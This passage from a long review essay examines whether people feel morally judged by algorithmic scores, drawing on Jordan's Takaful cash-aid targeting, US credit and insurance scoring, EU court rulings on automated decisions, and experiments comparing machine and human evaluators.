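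The National Aid Fund disputed this, saying that applicants could list expenses about 20% higher than their income. It had set the limit because many people were claiming high expenses and no income. That concern is reasonable, but the limit would still have let Abdelhameed report only about 300 of his 460 dinars in expenses. He could not have shown the full gap between what he earned and what he needed, which was why he needed aid.

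Mariam lived in one of the poorest villages in the country. Her family received Takaful in 2021 and lost it in 2022. "The car destroyed us," she said. They used it to fetch water and sometimes couldn't afford fuel. Under the rules in 2023, a car less than five years old disqualified a family, and an older one lowered its chances. Using more water or electricity also counted against a family, though poor families often have badly insulated homes and old appliances.

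Abdelhameed and Mariam objected that the program had misunderstood their lives, but neither is quoted as saying that it had judged their character. Their experience is closer to that of the homeless applicants who felt that an agency had dismissed their suffering than to that of the Dutch parents whom officials called fraudsters.

One rule did support a harsher reading. The algorithm gave larger families priority but counted only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women, unlike men, can't pass citizenship to their children. It therefore treated a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and four children as a household of one, and she could reasonably conclude that her children didn't count.

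The fund replied that the indicators measured several kinds of poverty. It said that, apart from a few strict rules such as the one on newer cars, no single fact could exclude a family. It refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing", so Mariam could not find out whether the car was the reason. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" antipoverty programs, and said that technology was no substitute for contact between institutions and people.

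Human Rights Watch advocates a policy here as well as reporting evidence. In *Jordan Poverty Targeting Algorithms Harm Rights* (2023), which announced the findings, it urges Jordan and the World Bank to phase out this kind of targeting and move toward benefits for everyone. Its interviews are good evidence that some applicants felt misunderstood, but they can't show how many did.

### Why people explained their scores differently

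The formulas in Mexico and Jordan worked in much the same way, so the difference probably came from what people knew and how they found out.

Mexican villagers answered a census, sometimes without knowing its purpose, and later saw some of their neighbors collecting money. Jordanians applied for help, filled in a form about their rent and car, and were refused. People can more easily attribute a result to luck when they never applied and nobody told them the criteria. After answering detailed questions on a form, they have something specific to dispute.

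The wording probably mattered too. Mexican families were given no explanation, so they could supply any they liked, including a kind one. Jordan's message, "not among the poorest," made that much harder. It was more informative, and closer to the truth than talk of a lottery, but it contradicted what some people knew about their own lives.

People also differed in which other families they could compare themselves with. In a village where everyone seems equally poor, a family that doesn't get the money can see that many others didn't either, and that the choice was arbitrary. An applicant in Amman may have only an unpaid electricity bill to compare the message with.

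Some of the contrast may come from how the research was done. The Mexican focus groups were part of an official evaluation, and people who still hoped to get onto the list had a reason to sound patient. Human Rights Watch was looking for harm. Nobody has asked both groups the same questions, so the effect of each of these differences is unknown.

In the Mexican case, attributing selection to luck made people feel less judged, but that explanation was false, and it lasted partly because officials kept the real one to themselves. A government could make luck a real factor by holding a lottery among families near the cut-off.

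### A ranking with "moral" in its name

Most poverty scores have plain names, but Nowak (November 2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes a model "for moral judgement in humanitarian aid allocation". It is meant for aid agencies that can't help everyone. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025. Nowak argues that if software is going to rank people, it should follow the judgment of many cultures instead of a programmer's preferences.

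The plan is to ask people in six languages to work through 27 dilemmas about who should get aid. The model would learn from their choices how much weight they give to seven criteria, then use those weights to score households. Nowak is keeping the names of the criteria secret until August 2030 so that they don't influence future participants.

The model has not yet learned from real people's answers. Nowak invented a population with known moral views, simulated 5.6 million sessions of its answers, and checked whether the model could recover those views. It passed all 16 checks. This is a sensible way to test the mathematics, but it provides no evidence about what real people think is right. Only 12 people had tried the questionnaire, and Nowak set their answers aside as internal testing.

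Even with real answers, the moral score wouldn't determine who gets help, because a separate planner has to fit the aid into a budget. Suppose an agency wants to meet as much need as it can with $900. Household A has a score of 90, but helping it would cost the full $900 because it lives at the end of a washed-out road. Households B, C and D each score 60 and would cost $300 apiece. The agency would meet 90 points of need by helping A, or 180 by helping the other three, so it helps those three even though A has the strongest moral claim.

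That may well be the right decision. But if A's family heard only that a "moral" model had ranked everyone, they might think people around the world had judged their case weak, when in fact they had come first and lost their place because of the road.

Under Nowak's rule, the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule is worth having because it keeps a person responsible for each refusal, but it won't make much difference to a family still in the queue when the money runs out.

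## Credit scores

A credit score is easier to read as a moral judgment than most priority scores, because people can change it by what they do and it affects so many parts of their lives. Most Americans can look up their score on a phone, read the main reasons for it, and raise it by paying bills on time, whereas families refused cash aid in Jordan couldn't see how much their car or electricity bill had counted against them. The score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, but landlords, employers and insurers consult credit records too.

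Some evidence comes from borrowers who gave interviews or took part in a very large field experiment. Lawmakers left the fullest record of a moral argument about credit scores, and sociologists make the boldest claims.

### What goes into a score

The best-known American credit score comes from the Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO, and runs from 300 to 850. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, list its five factors. Payment history counts for 35% and the length of a person's credit history for 15%. The rest depends on how much the person owes, what kinds of credit they use and how often they have recently applied for more. As with a poverty score, statisticians use past records to set the weights, here according to how well each factor predicted missed payments.

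Suppose three people each have a score of 740 before something goes wrong. The points here are invented.

| | What the credit record shows | Score | Score if medical debts don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa's insurer refuses to pay a hospital bill | $900 debt with a collector | 660 | 740 |
| Kyle ignores reminders about a furniture bill | $900 debt with a collector | 660 | 660 |
| Joan pays a hospital with her credit card and can't keep up | Late card payments | 660 | 660 |

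The formula treats Teresa and Kyle alike because it contains nothing about why they didn't pay. Leaving out medical debts would help Teresa but not Joan, whose hospital bill is now ordinary credit card debt.

Some newer formulas give less weight to medical debts or ignore them, and the big American credit bureaus have stopped reporting the smallest debts. In January 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to remove the rest from the reports lenders see. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule that July.

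### Insurers and lawmakers argue about blame

American car insurers began using credit scores in the early 1990s to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Some drivers' premiums doubled. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied the resulting dispute using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings, mostly from regulators and legislatures.

Insurers argued that the scores were fair to use because they predicted which customers would cost them money. Regulators eventually accepted the statistics but kept asking why the scores worked, which exasperated the industry. One actuary told a Florida hearing that nobody could prove why any risk factor worked, and that past driving tickets didn't cause future accidents either.

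Industry witnesses suggested that credit scores predict insurance claims because careless people both miss loan payments and run stop signs. The insurance commissioner of Arkansas thought the reason was that a driver on the minimum wage has to claim for a $500 repair, while a richer driver pays for it and doesn't tell the insurer. At a congressional hearing in 2010, a witness conceded having seen no study showing that the scores predicted accidents, as opposed to claims.

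Either explanation could produce the same correlation, so the statistics couldn't settle the argument. Lawmakers were generally willing to let careless people pay more, but many didn't want people charged more for being poor.

Some officials asked how people came to have low scores. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents, who had paid cash for everything, would be charged more because they had never borrowed. Georgia's insurance commissioner objected to formulas that lowered people's scores when a lender had failed to report how much they owed.

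Twenty-nine states adopted all or part of a model law that requires insurers to make exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances". These include serious illness, a death in the family, divorce, identity theft, losing a job for three months or more, and military deployment overseas. People usually have some say in whether they divorce or join the military, so lawmakers were protecting respectable choices as well as excusing bad luck. The model law also protects the sensible choice to compare lenders, by counting several mortgage inquiries within 30 days as one.

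Kiviat calls this de-commensuration, taking a single number apart to separate people it had grouped together. Teresa might get an exception if a serious injury had put her in the hospital, but Kyle has nothing to put on the form.

Lawmakers did much less about disadvantages they couldn't trace to an event in one person's life. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that more than a quarter of African Americans in its sample had insurance scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% had scores in the highest tenth. The legislators who wrote the model law discussed the scores' effects on minorities and poor people and decided not to address those effects.

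Few states banned the practice, partly because drivers with good credit would have lost their discounts. Polls suggested that Oregon voters would approve a ban in 2006. But public opinion turned against the ban after the insurance industry spent $5 million on messages defending the scores and arguing that people with good credit shouldn't subsidize everyone else.

This dispute is good evidence that people in power read credit scores as moral judgments. Most of the lawmakers accepted that a low score could show irresponsibility, and they wanted exceptions for people who weren't to blame. The exceptions may hurt drivers who don't qualify for them, because once the state has excused illness, divorce and layoffs, anyone who still pays extra seems to have no excuse. The Society Pages, a sociology site, asks in its summary of the research who will be protected if people object to algorithms only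 on behalf of the "good".

In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how fair it was for insurers and lenders to use various kinds of information, from credit scores to web browsing. Respondents drew strong moral distinctions between these kinds of information, even after hearing that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. Many of them presumably had credit scores, but they were judging a practice, so their answers don't show how they felt about their own scores.

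### Cases and stories

In later work, Kiviat argues that the form of the data is part of the problem. To compare millions of people, a company has to record each of them as a case, a row in a table with the same columns for everyone. This removes the order of events, the person's intentions and the pressure they were under, which people usually need to know to decide whether someone deserves what happens to them.

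The argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Comparative justice is about how people fare relative to one another, such as whether Black and white applicants with the same record get the same loan. Noncomparative justice is about whether one person gets their due, whatever happens to others. If judges sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years, they would treat all jaywalkers equally, but each sentence would still be unjust.

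Tables suit the first kind of question. Kiviat found that researchers on algorithmic fairness, who work with tables, define fairness almost entirely by comparing people or groups. People turn to stories for the second kind. Consumer advocates, for example, have opposed adding utility bills to credit scores by describing a poor family that falls behind on its heating bill in January and intends to catch up in spring.

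Kiviat doesn't think stories are better overall. Nobody would have found the racial gap in insurance scores by listening to drivers one at a time. A sympathetic listener can also forgive some people more readily than others, which reintroduces bias.

A borrower can be right that she did nothing wrong even when the lender is right that it treated her like everyone else with the same credit record. A better formula may help her only partly. Adding a column for medical debt would record one more fact, but it still wouldn't show how her hospital bill was connected to her credit card debt.

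### Does a score make luck look like merit?

The sociologists Fourcade and Healy think scores increasingly shape people's chances in life, because a person's class depends partly on how companies sort them. They also think this sorting makes people's position in the market look earned.

Their argument starts with reforms most people would welcome. In the 1970s, American law stopped lenders from judging applicants by race, sex or marital status. Lenders turned to records of each applicant's own borrowing, which seemed much fairer. But people tend to treat behavior as a choice. If two friends lose their jobs and one has a mother who pays his credit card bill, his record will look responsible and his friend's will look careless. Their scores will affect what each pays to borrow, so the difference can grow.

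A score built from individual behavior is also harder to fight politically than a rule against lending to women. People with low scores have no obvious group to organize, and each appears solely responsible for their own score.

Fourcade and Healy give a plausible account of how a society could come to mistake luck for merit. Their account is much weaker as a description of what scored people feel, because they base their claim that people are likely to experience their outcomes as morally deserved on theory rather than interviews. They also say they don't know whether the trends they describe will fully develop.

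Chorev (2025), reviewing the book in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, doubts its prediction that a person's many scores will merge into something like one overall ranking. A credit card company and a university want to know different things about people, so they have little reason to share a measure. Chorev sees little evidence of such a merger outside China's social credit system. She also finds a tension between the book's claim that scoring has created a new kind of society and its claim that scoring mostly repeats old inequalities.

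Kiviat found that once lawmakers had thought about how people got low scores, they often refused to accept that the scores were deserved. People with low scores may be even harder to convince. Teresa knows about the hospital bill, but a landlord who checks her credit doesn't. If scores do make luck look like merit, the effect is probably strongest on people looking at somebody else's score or at a good score of their own. The Oregon campaign appealed to drivers with good scores.

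### Shame, hope and checking the number

Salon's *Let's normalize talking about our credit histories* (2025) quotes a woman named Brown who missed a $25 credit card payment because she forgot to borrow the money during a hectic holiday season. Her score was already low, and it took several years to recover. She said she felt "so much shame and embarrassment" that she hadn't managed to pay $25 on time.

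Brown clearly judged herself, but the score may not have been the cause. People in Boston who talked to researchers about their debts also described shame, guilt and a strong sense of personal responsibility, and debt can produce those feelings without any score. The score may have made Brown's feelings worse by keeping a small mistake visible for years.

*The Influence of Bad Credit on Consumers' Identities* (2017), which draws on in-depth interviews, describes bad credit as a major life event that damages people's sense of who they are. It links this damage to losing the ability to buy the things that had supported their identity, which is a different harm from feeling insulted by a credit score.

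In another set of interviews, 72 low-income mothers, most of whom identified as Black or Hispanic, were more hopeful. According to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New paper sheds light on mothers with low incomes' views on credit*, they had not given up on credit scoring despite the barriers they faced, and many connected it with hopes of financial independence and security for their families. J. Michael Collins, one of the researchers, said they could "play the credit score game" to pursue their goals. Someone who treats a score as a game might be proud of winning without thinking that the score measures character.

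The Centre for Responsible Credit's *Crossed wires* reports on interviews with 30 people in Britain on low to median incomes. More than two-thirds checked their credit score at least once a month, and some were highly sensitive to changes in it. The Centre's *Credit score marketing needs urgent reform*, which covers the larger second phase of the research, found that a third of low-to-middle-income borrowers had cut day-to-day spending to protect their scores. They may have feared losing access to credit, which is reason enough to worry about a score.

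Companies encourage people to read their credit scores as moral judgments. *Equipping entrepreneurs* examines online products that let people follow their scores and try to improve them. These products treat a borrower as someone running a small business whose main asset is a good record. If the score falls, the borrower may well feel responsible.

*More Than a Number* (2021), a poll by Self Financial, found that 47% of 1,000 Black Americans with poor credit worried about being judged for their low score, and 43% would rather talk to friends about their sex life than their credit. Self Financial sells products for building credit, so it had an interest in finding that bad credit was embarrassing. People who expect a friend or landlord to judge them may also disagree with the judgment.

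This evidence suggests that some people feel ashamed of bad credit. It doesn't show how common the feeling is, or how much the score adds to the distress of owing money. The evidence that people feel proud of good credit is even weaker.

### Showing 400,000 borrowers their scores

If a low score feels like a condemnation, showing it to people might make them give up. Homonoff and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. From June 2015, all of them could see their FICO score on the lender's website. The researchers randomly chose about 90% to receive quarterly emails saying that a new score was available. The emails didn't contain the score, so people had to log in to see it.

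By the end of the second year, 31% of the people who got emails had looked, compared with 19% of the rest. Most effects were small, which isn't surprising when so many people ignored the emails.

| After one year | Effect of getting the emails | Estimated effect of looking because of them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a payment at least 30 days late | 0.7 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Average credit score | 0.7 points higher | 8.2 points higher |
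| Chance of a score below the subprime line of 620 | 0.4 points lower | 5.1 points lower |

The first and third rows are in percentage points. The right-hand column assumes the emails worked only by getting people to look at their score page. Two results count against the possibility that the lender's emails also worked by reminding people to pay. People whose emails stopped after three quarters were doing just as well a year later. In a follow-up survey, people in the email group were less likely to overestimate their scores, which suggests some had learned they were doing worse than they thought.

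The emails helped borrowers who started with scores of about 600 to 638 the most, cutting their late payments by 3.2 percentage points. Borrowers with the lowest scores improved much less. Homonoff and colleagues point out that more of them were already at least 90 days behind, so they may have had no money to pay with. The overall effect on late payments had faded by the end of two years, but the gain in scores mostly lasted.

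The experiment shows that telling people their scores doesn't generally make them pay less reliably. It can't show whether the borrowers felt ashamed, proud or merely better informed, because the published survey results cover knowledge, not feelings. Only 3,511 people answered that survey. The borrowers were 25 on average and all had obtained student loans, so older people who have repeatedly been refused credit might react differently.

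Each borrower who looked also saw two reason codes, standard phrases explaining what had lowered the score. One that Sallie Mae used, "You owe too much on revolving accounts" (credit cards and the like), is close to a scolding. Another was for having too few of these accounts, which could puzzle anyone whose parents had taught them to stay out of debt.

### What lenders have to explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires American lenders that refuse credit to state the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If a lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that hurt it, usually up to four. Insurers, too, must notify customers when a credit report leads to a higher price. Many drivers learned from these notices that their credit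 affected their insurance, and the public argument that Kiviat studied might never have started without them.

These notices help people find errors and can rule out some insulting explanations. An applicant who reads "recent collection on your credit report" at least knows that the lender named a debt, not her accent or address. But Teresa and Kyle would get the same phrase, and the law doesn't require the lender to add that it hasn't decided whose fault the debt was.

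In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, said that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. Rotterdam's welfare office and Austria's employment service made similar arguments about their scores. On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

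On the same day, the court ruled that SCHUFA couldn't keep records of discharge from bankruptcy for longer than the public register did. SCHUFA had kept them for three years and the register for six months. A discharge is supposed to let a person take part in economic life again, and a longer record makes that harder. Some American states have a similar rule for insurance, under which missed payments stop counting after a few years.

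The second major ruling, on February 27, 2025, concerned an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had used their data to reach the result. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

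From an explanation of that kind, someone in Teresa's position could learn that her score would have been 740 without the hospital debt. She would be less likely to mistake the effect of a single bill for a general opinion of her. Kyle would learn the same about his furniture bill, but he might find it less comforting.

In both rulings, the court interpreted the regulation as it stood at the time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article on automated decisions to make such decisions easier to use for contracts.

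### Scoring people for trustworthiness

Credit agencies say they measure the risk of default, whereas a social scoring system openly rates people's conduct and rewards or penalizes them in another area of life. In *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, Loefflad and Grossklags (2024) tested such a system at two German universities and analyzed 375 participants' answers.

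People played a money game in groups of four, in changing pairs, for 18 rounds. Each player started each round with 10 units. The first player in a pair could send some to the second, who received double that amount and chose how much to return. If the first player sent 4, the second received 8 and had to return at least 6 to count as trustworthy. Returning 6 left both players with 12. Everyone began with a score of 1,000 and lost points for returning less than the trustworthy amount. Anyone who ended with 985 or less had a bad score. Participants knew that a good score was supposed to show that they valued fairness and equality.

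Afterward, participants imagined that their city used the score to hand out either cultural perks or an advantage in university admissions. The 92 people with bad scores felt less respected than the 283 with good ones, and considered the system less fair and less legitimate. Those with bad scores also planned to return more money next time, but this was unrelated to how legitimate they thought the system was. Loefflad and Grossklags suggest that these people may have felt coerced. Raising the stakes from museum visits to university places made little difference overall, though people with good scores felt more respected when the stakes were higher.

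These results fit the idea that a bad score feels disrespectful, but participants' scores depended on how they played. People who return less money may already be more suspicious of authority, which could explain some of the gap. The consequences were also imaginary. And the researchers had told participants that the score reflected their values, so the experiment can't show that people would interpret a score the same way without being told this.

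The EU has since banned some systems of this kind. The ban in the 2021 proposal for its AI Act covered only public authorities, but the final version also applies to companies and took effect in February 2025. It covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did.

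Ordinary credit scoring is still legal. The European Commission's guidelines treat a lender's check on relevant financial information as outside the ban, and the Act separately lists AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A car insurer that used AI to raise someone's price over an unpaid hospital bill might be closer to what the ban covers. The insurer would probably defend the increase as American insurers did in the 1990s, by saying that people with unpaid bills file more claims.

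## Experiments on whether people feel judged by a machine

People who feel insulted by a low score rarely know how they would have felt if a person had given them the same score. Researchers can estimate the difference by telling one group that a machine evaluated them and another that a person did, while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

The participants were mostly job applicants, workers, customers and members of online survey panels. Many only imagined being evaluated by a machine, though some studies involved people whom a machine had really evaluated. None of the researchers recruited people because they were waiting for an organ, an apartment or a benefit payment.

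In some experiments, people worry less about being judged by a machine than by a person, but in others they feel less respected by the machine. These results seem contradictory at first.

Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a *d* of 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the lower-scoring group about 64% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

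### Less worry about being watched

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments with 3,499 people on how workers feel about being tracked. In one, 117 students chose between two apps that would monitor them during a test. An algorithm analyzed the data from one app, and a company analyst analyzed the data from the other. Almost four in five chose the algorithm. After the test, 17% of the students who believed that only an algorithm had tracked them wrote about feeling judged, compared with 36% of those who believed a person was involved. These percentages are rough because they come from only 91 written answers.

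In another experiment, 215 MBA students considered two imaginary job offers. Both companies made staff wear a badge that tracked their social interactions, but one had an algorithm analyze the data and the other had a person do it. The students expected to worry less about other people's opinions of them at the company with the algorithm, and they were more willing to work there. Neither job was popular, though. When the researchers repeated the study with other people and added a company that didn't track anyone, participants preferred that one.

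An app that only gives feedback differs from a score that decides who gets help. Raveendhran and Fast therefore told some of 1,101 employed Americans that the company would use tracking data only to help them improve, and told the others that it would use the data to make decisions about staff. People were less willing to accept tracking when the data would be used for decisions, but in both cases they favored tracking by an algorithm over tracking by a person by a similar margin.

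It may also matter which person does the tracking. Among people who disliked being tracked, those tracked by someone in their own company were the most inclined to quit, followed by those tracked by a stranger at another firm, and then those tracked by an algorithm.

In the experiment that measured feeling judged most directly, 1,003 American adults imagined working in an airline's call center, where they could wear a smartwatch that tracked them. They rated how much they would feel "evaluated" and "judged". The average was 5.27 out of 7 with an algorithm and 5.81 with a person. Both figures are well above the midpoint of 4, so people expected to feel judged either way, though less so with an algorithm.

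### Refusals from people and from programs

Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier (2025) compared how applicants coped after a person or an algorithm rejected their online job application. According to Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026), people rejected by an algorithm brooded less (*d* = 0.51) and blamed themselves less (*d* = 0.46). They were more likely to think they were a poor match for that particular job, while people rejected by a person were more likely to think they had sent a weak application or were worse than the other candidates.

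Applicants' immediate emotions did not differ significantly between the two groups, although those rejected by the algorithm reported somewhat weaker negative emotions (*d* = 0.33). The effect sizes and significance levels imply a sample of only about 130 people, and a study that small would miss a real difference of *d* = 0.33 about half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of rejection feel the same at first.

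Psychologists study such explanations under the name attribution theory, which concerns whether people see the cause of what happens to them in themselves ("my application was weak") or in something outside them ("their rules are silly"). People protect their self-esteem by taking credit for good outcomes and finding outside causes for bad ones.

In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to customers in ten studies. Customers reacted less warmly when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, but the difference was smaller for rejections. The researchers argue that people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance if a person made the decision, but can easily blame a rejection on something else whether it comes from a person or an algorithm.

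In one of these studies, participants applied to an imaginary country club, and all of them got in. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that they felt better about the club when a person named Sam had reviewed their application than when a robot had. Giving the algorithm the name Sam and a cartoon face mostly removed the difference. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, said that companies worry about letting algorithms deliver bad news, but the harm seems to come from letting them deliver good news.

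These results suggest that people take an acceptance from another person partly as a compliment. Someone who gets an apartment because a computer ranked them highly might be just as glad to have it but feel less personally chosen.

*For me or against me?* reports a different result for refusals. In six experiments with 2,794 people, participants thought an unfavorable decision was fairer when it came from AI than from a person, and they reacted less negatively. They saw the AI as unemotional, which seems to have made its refusals easier to accept. Reminding people that AI can be biased weakened the effect.

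### Less respect from a machine

In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked people whether an evaluation had treated them with respect. Two of their four studies are especially useful because the participants had been through real job interviews.

One study compared 98 Americans interviewed by an AI in the past year with 99 interviewed by a person over Zoom. On a scale from 1 to 5, respect averaged 3.91 for the AI interviews and 4.61 for the human ones. The study did not assign people to interviewers at random, and its published text and table are inconsistent about which group received more job offers. However, the gap remained after the researchers accounted for offers, pay and interview length.

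The other study was better controlled. It recruited 195 people who had dealt with both an AI and a human evaluator while applying for the same job, and randomly assigned each person to recall one or the other. Ratings of respect averaged 3.80 for the AI and 4.30 for the human. Getting a job offer made almost as much difference as having a human evaluator. An average of 3.80 is still fairly good, so the AI's lower rating doesn't mean that most people felt insulted.

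In the remaining two studies, people imagined receiving a performance review. Chun and colleagues wondered whether participants were picturing a friendly boss who knew them well, so in one study they made the human reviewer a distant senior manager. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. It seemed to arise because people thought the AI had paid less attention to their individual characteristics.

Being evaluated by a machine can also make people feel less important. In the last of five studies in *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024), 202 people suggested names for a coffee shop. GPT-3, an early language model, evaluated everyone, commenting on their first idea and scoring their second out of 50. The researchers told half the participants that this feedback came from a person and the other half that it came from an algorithm. Those told it came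 from an algorithm thought the company looked up to them less and treated them with less respect.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants' Perceptions* describes three experiments, with 249, 210 and 392 participants, on whether applicants think a company would treat people as objects. Participants read an imaginary job advertisement that said either software or the human resources team would screen their résumé. All the participants in the largest experiment were looking for work. Those in the software groups expected more dehumanizing treatment, by about 0.6 to 0.8 points out of 7. Whether the company then accepted or rejected them made no significant difference.

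Part of that gap may come from the wording. The advertisement with human screening promised an "in-depth screening" of the application and the one with software didn't, so some participants may have been reacting to the promise of careful attention as well as to the human screener.

### How both findings can be true

The researchers measured different feelings. The figures in the last column are Cohen's *d*, and all of them compare a machine with a person.

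| | Participants | Feeling measured | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast, badge | 215 | Worry about others' opinions | 0.54 lower |
| Raveendhran and Fast, smartwatch | 1,003 | Being evaluated and judged | 0.29 lower for job data, 0.43 lower for health data |
| Chun and colleagues, four studies | 993 | Being treated with respect | 0.75 lower |
| Jago and colleagues, coffee shop | 202 | Status in the company's eyes | 0.33 lower |
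| Jago and colleagues, coffee shop | 202 | Being treated with respect | 0.43 lower |

A person can feel less judged and less respected at the same time. Suppose a housing office turns down two applicants with identical scores. An officer went through Nadia's file and added up her points, while a computer did the same for Peter. Nadia may worry that the officer disapproved of her eviction. Peter is less likely to think anyone disapproved of him, but he may resent that nobody at the office spent ten minutes reading what he wrote.

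Nadia infers a judgment from the criterion, and Peter infers one from how he is treated. Using a machine probably makes Nadia's inference less likely, since people don't usually think of a machine as having an opinion of them. It makes Peter's more likely, because somebody decided that a machine was good enough for people like him.

The findings on rejected job applicants fit this account. Those rejected by an algorithm thought about how well they matched the job, while those rejected by a person thought about their own shortcomings. The study of imagined performance reviews supports the other half of the account, since people felt less respected when they believed that nobody had considered them as individuals. The résumé experiments also fit, because if people object to how a company handled their application, being accepted shouldn't necessarily make them feel better about it. The group-value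 model would predict this too.

But this interpretation hasn't been tested directly. Raveendhran and Fast didn't ask about respect, and Chun and colleagues didn't ask whether people worried about being judged. Researchers would have to ask the same people about both. The worry that Raveendhran and Fast measured is also broader than worry about being judged by a criterion, since someone can dread being watched without knowing what the watcher is looking for.

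### Results that don't fit

The evidence on refusals only partly fits this account. If a machine's verdict feels less personal, its refusals should hurt less, as they did in the German study and in *For me or against me?*. Yalcin and colleagues found little difference, possibly because they looked mainly at how customers felt about the company. People can be equally annoyed with a company in both cases but blame themselves more in one. But Yalcin and colleagues also argue that people find it easy to blame something else for a refusal from either source, which evidently wasn't so easy for the applicants who blamed themselves after a human rejection.

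The experiments also disagree about bias. Participants in the smartwatch study expected an algorithm's feedback to be more trustworthy and objective than a person's. Chun and colleagues found that people generally rated AI evaluations as more biased, though the difference was smaller than the one for respect and wasn't significant in their last study. People who feel disrespected may mark down everything else about the evaluation, whereas the difference between judgment by criterion and judgment by treatment doesn't explain the disagreement. When participants imagined performance reviews for an investment bank, written by a person or an algorithm, AI was rated less biased once the researchers accounted for how respected people felt.

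In the same experiment, half the participants imagined that the review was about an employee named Jason, and they thought the AI had disrespected him about as much as other participants thought it had disrespected them. Those who imagined Jason's review weren't inferring anything about their own worth from it, so some of what these studies measure may be a general belief that machines shouldn't evaluate people, rather than a feeling of having been slighted.

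Jago and colleagues think workers managed by an algorithm lose status because people assume that an algorithm can manage only simple work. In one of their studies, 802 people rated a remote data job as less complex if an algorithm managed it, and lower complexity ratings went with lower status ratings. This inference is about the job, not about how the company treats the worker. It may not carry over to a hospital waiting list, where having a computer rank the patients doesn't suggest that their illness is simple.

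### Who should allocate tutors?

Two other research teams asked about scarce help, although they measured fairness and acceptability instead of feelings of judgment.

In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in November 2021. Their main results cover 4,378 parents, about 39% of whom had no child in school at the time. The parents read about an imaginary school district that had too few tutors for the students who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade.

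Each parent compared the algorithm with one other method. All the methods took some account of grades or test scores and family finances.

| Current method | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
|---|---|
| Lottery with better odds for some students | 81% |
| Simple rule | 61% |
| Requests from parents, or a counselor's judgment | 54% to 56% |

The lottery's poor showing counts against the idea that leaving more to chance will make a ranking easier to accept. Many parents worried that a lottery would waste tutors, and one said it "may miss a student that really needs it". Some villagers in Mexico had found luck a comfortable explanation for missing out on cash aid, but they were explaining a decision that officials had already made, while these parents were choosing a method in advance.

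Parents also disagreed about whether it was good that an algorithm has no personal knowledge of the children. One liked that it "doesn't care who the student is". Another complained, "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does." This can reassure a parent who fears favoritism and alarm one who thinks a teacher or parent knows best.

These differences were larger by education and politics than by race. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than letting parents request a tutor, compared with 40% of those with no education beyond high school. The figures were 62% for liberals and 32% for conservatives. Johnson and Zhang expected poorer parents to distrust requests, since other research shows that schools respond more readily to richer parents. But less educated parents were more likely to favor requests, perhaps because they valued having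 a say.

The researchers then told everyone that the algorithm had wrongly rated children who moved often as not needing help, because it lacked their old school records, and that many of these children came from poor families. Of the parents who had first thought the algorithm fairer, 37% now said the district shouldn't use it. Parents with a high school education or less were about 10 percentage points more likely to turn against it than college graduates. Those with incomes under $30,000 were about 8 points more likely to do so than those earning over $100,000.

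The parents most like the families the algorithm had failed reacted most strongly, even though no real child had lost a tutor. A survey of mostly well-off people would therefore probably underestimate how much poor families would object to such an error. It could also miss how many poor families would still support the algorithm, since most of its supporters in every income group continued to support it despite the error.

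### Who should order a waiting list?

In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) asked British online panels about waiting lists for specialists such as physiotherapists. In one study, 300 people judged imaginary centers that ranked patients. Half read that staff ran the centers, and half read that computer programs did. Each center had separate ratings of one to five stars for avoiding errors, avoiding bias, intelligent communication and empathy. Participants rated how appropriate it was for each center to make the decisions.

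When the ratings were equal, people preferred human staff. But an otherwise average computer program could match average staff if it had four stars for avoiding either errors or bias, or five stars for communication. Even five stars for empathy weren't enough, although participants found it hard to believe that a program could have any empathy.

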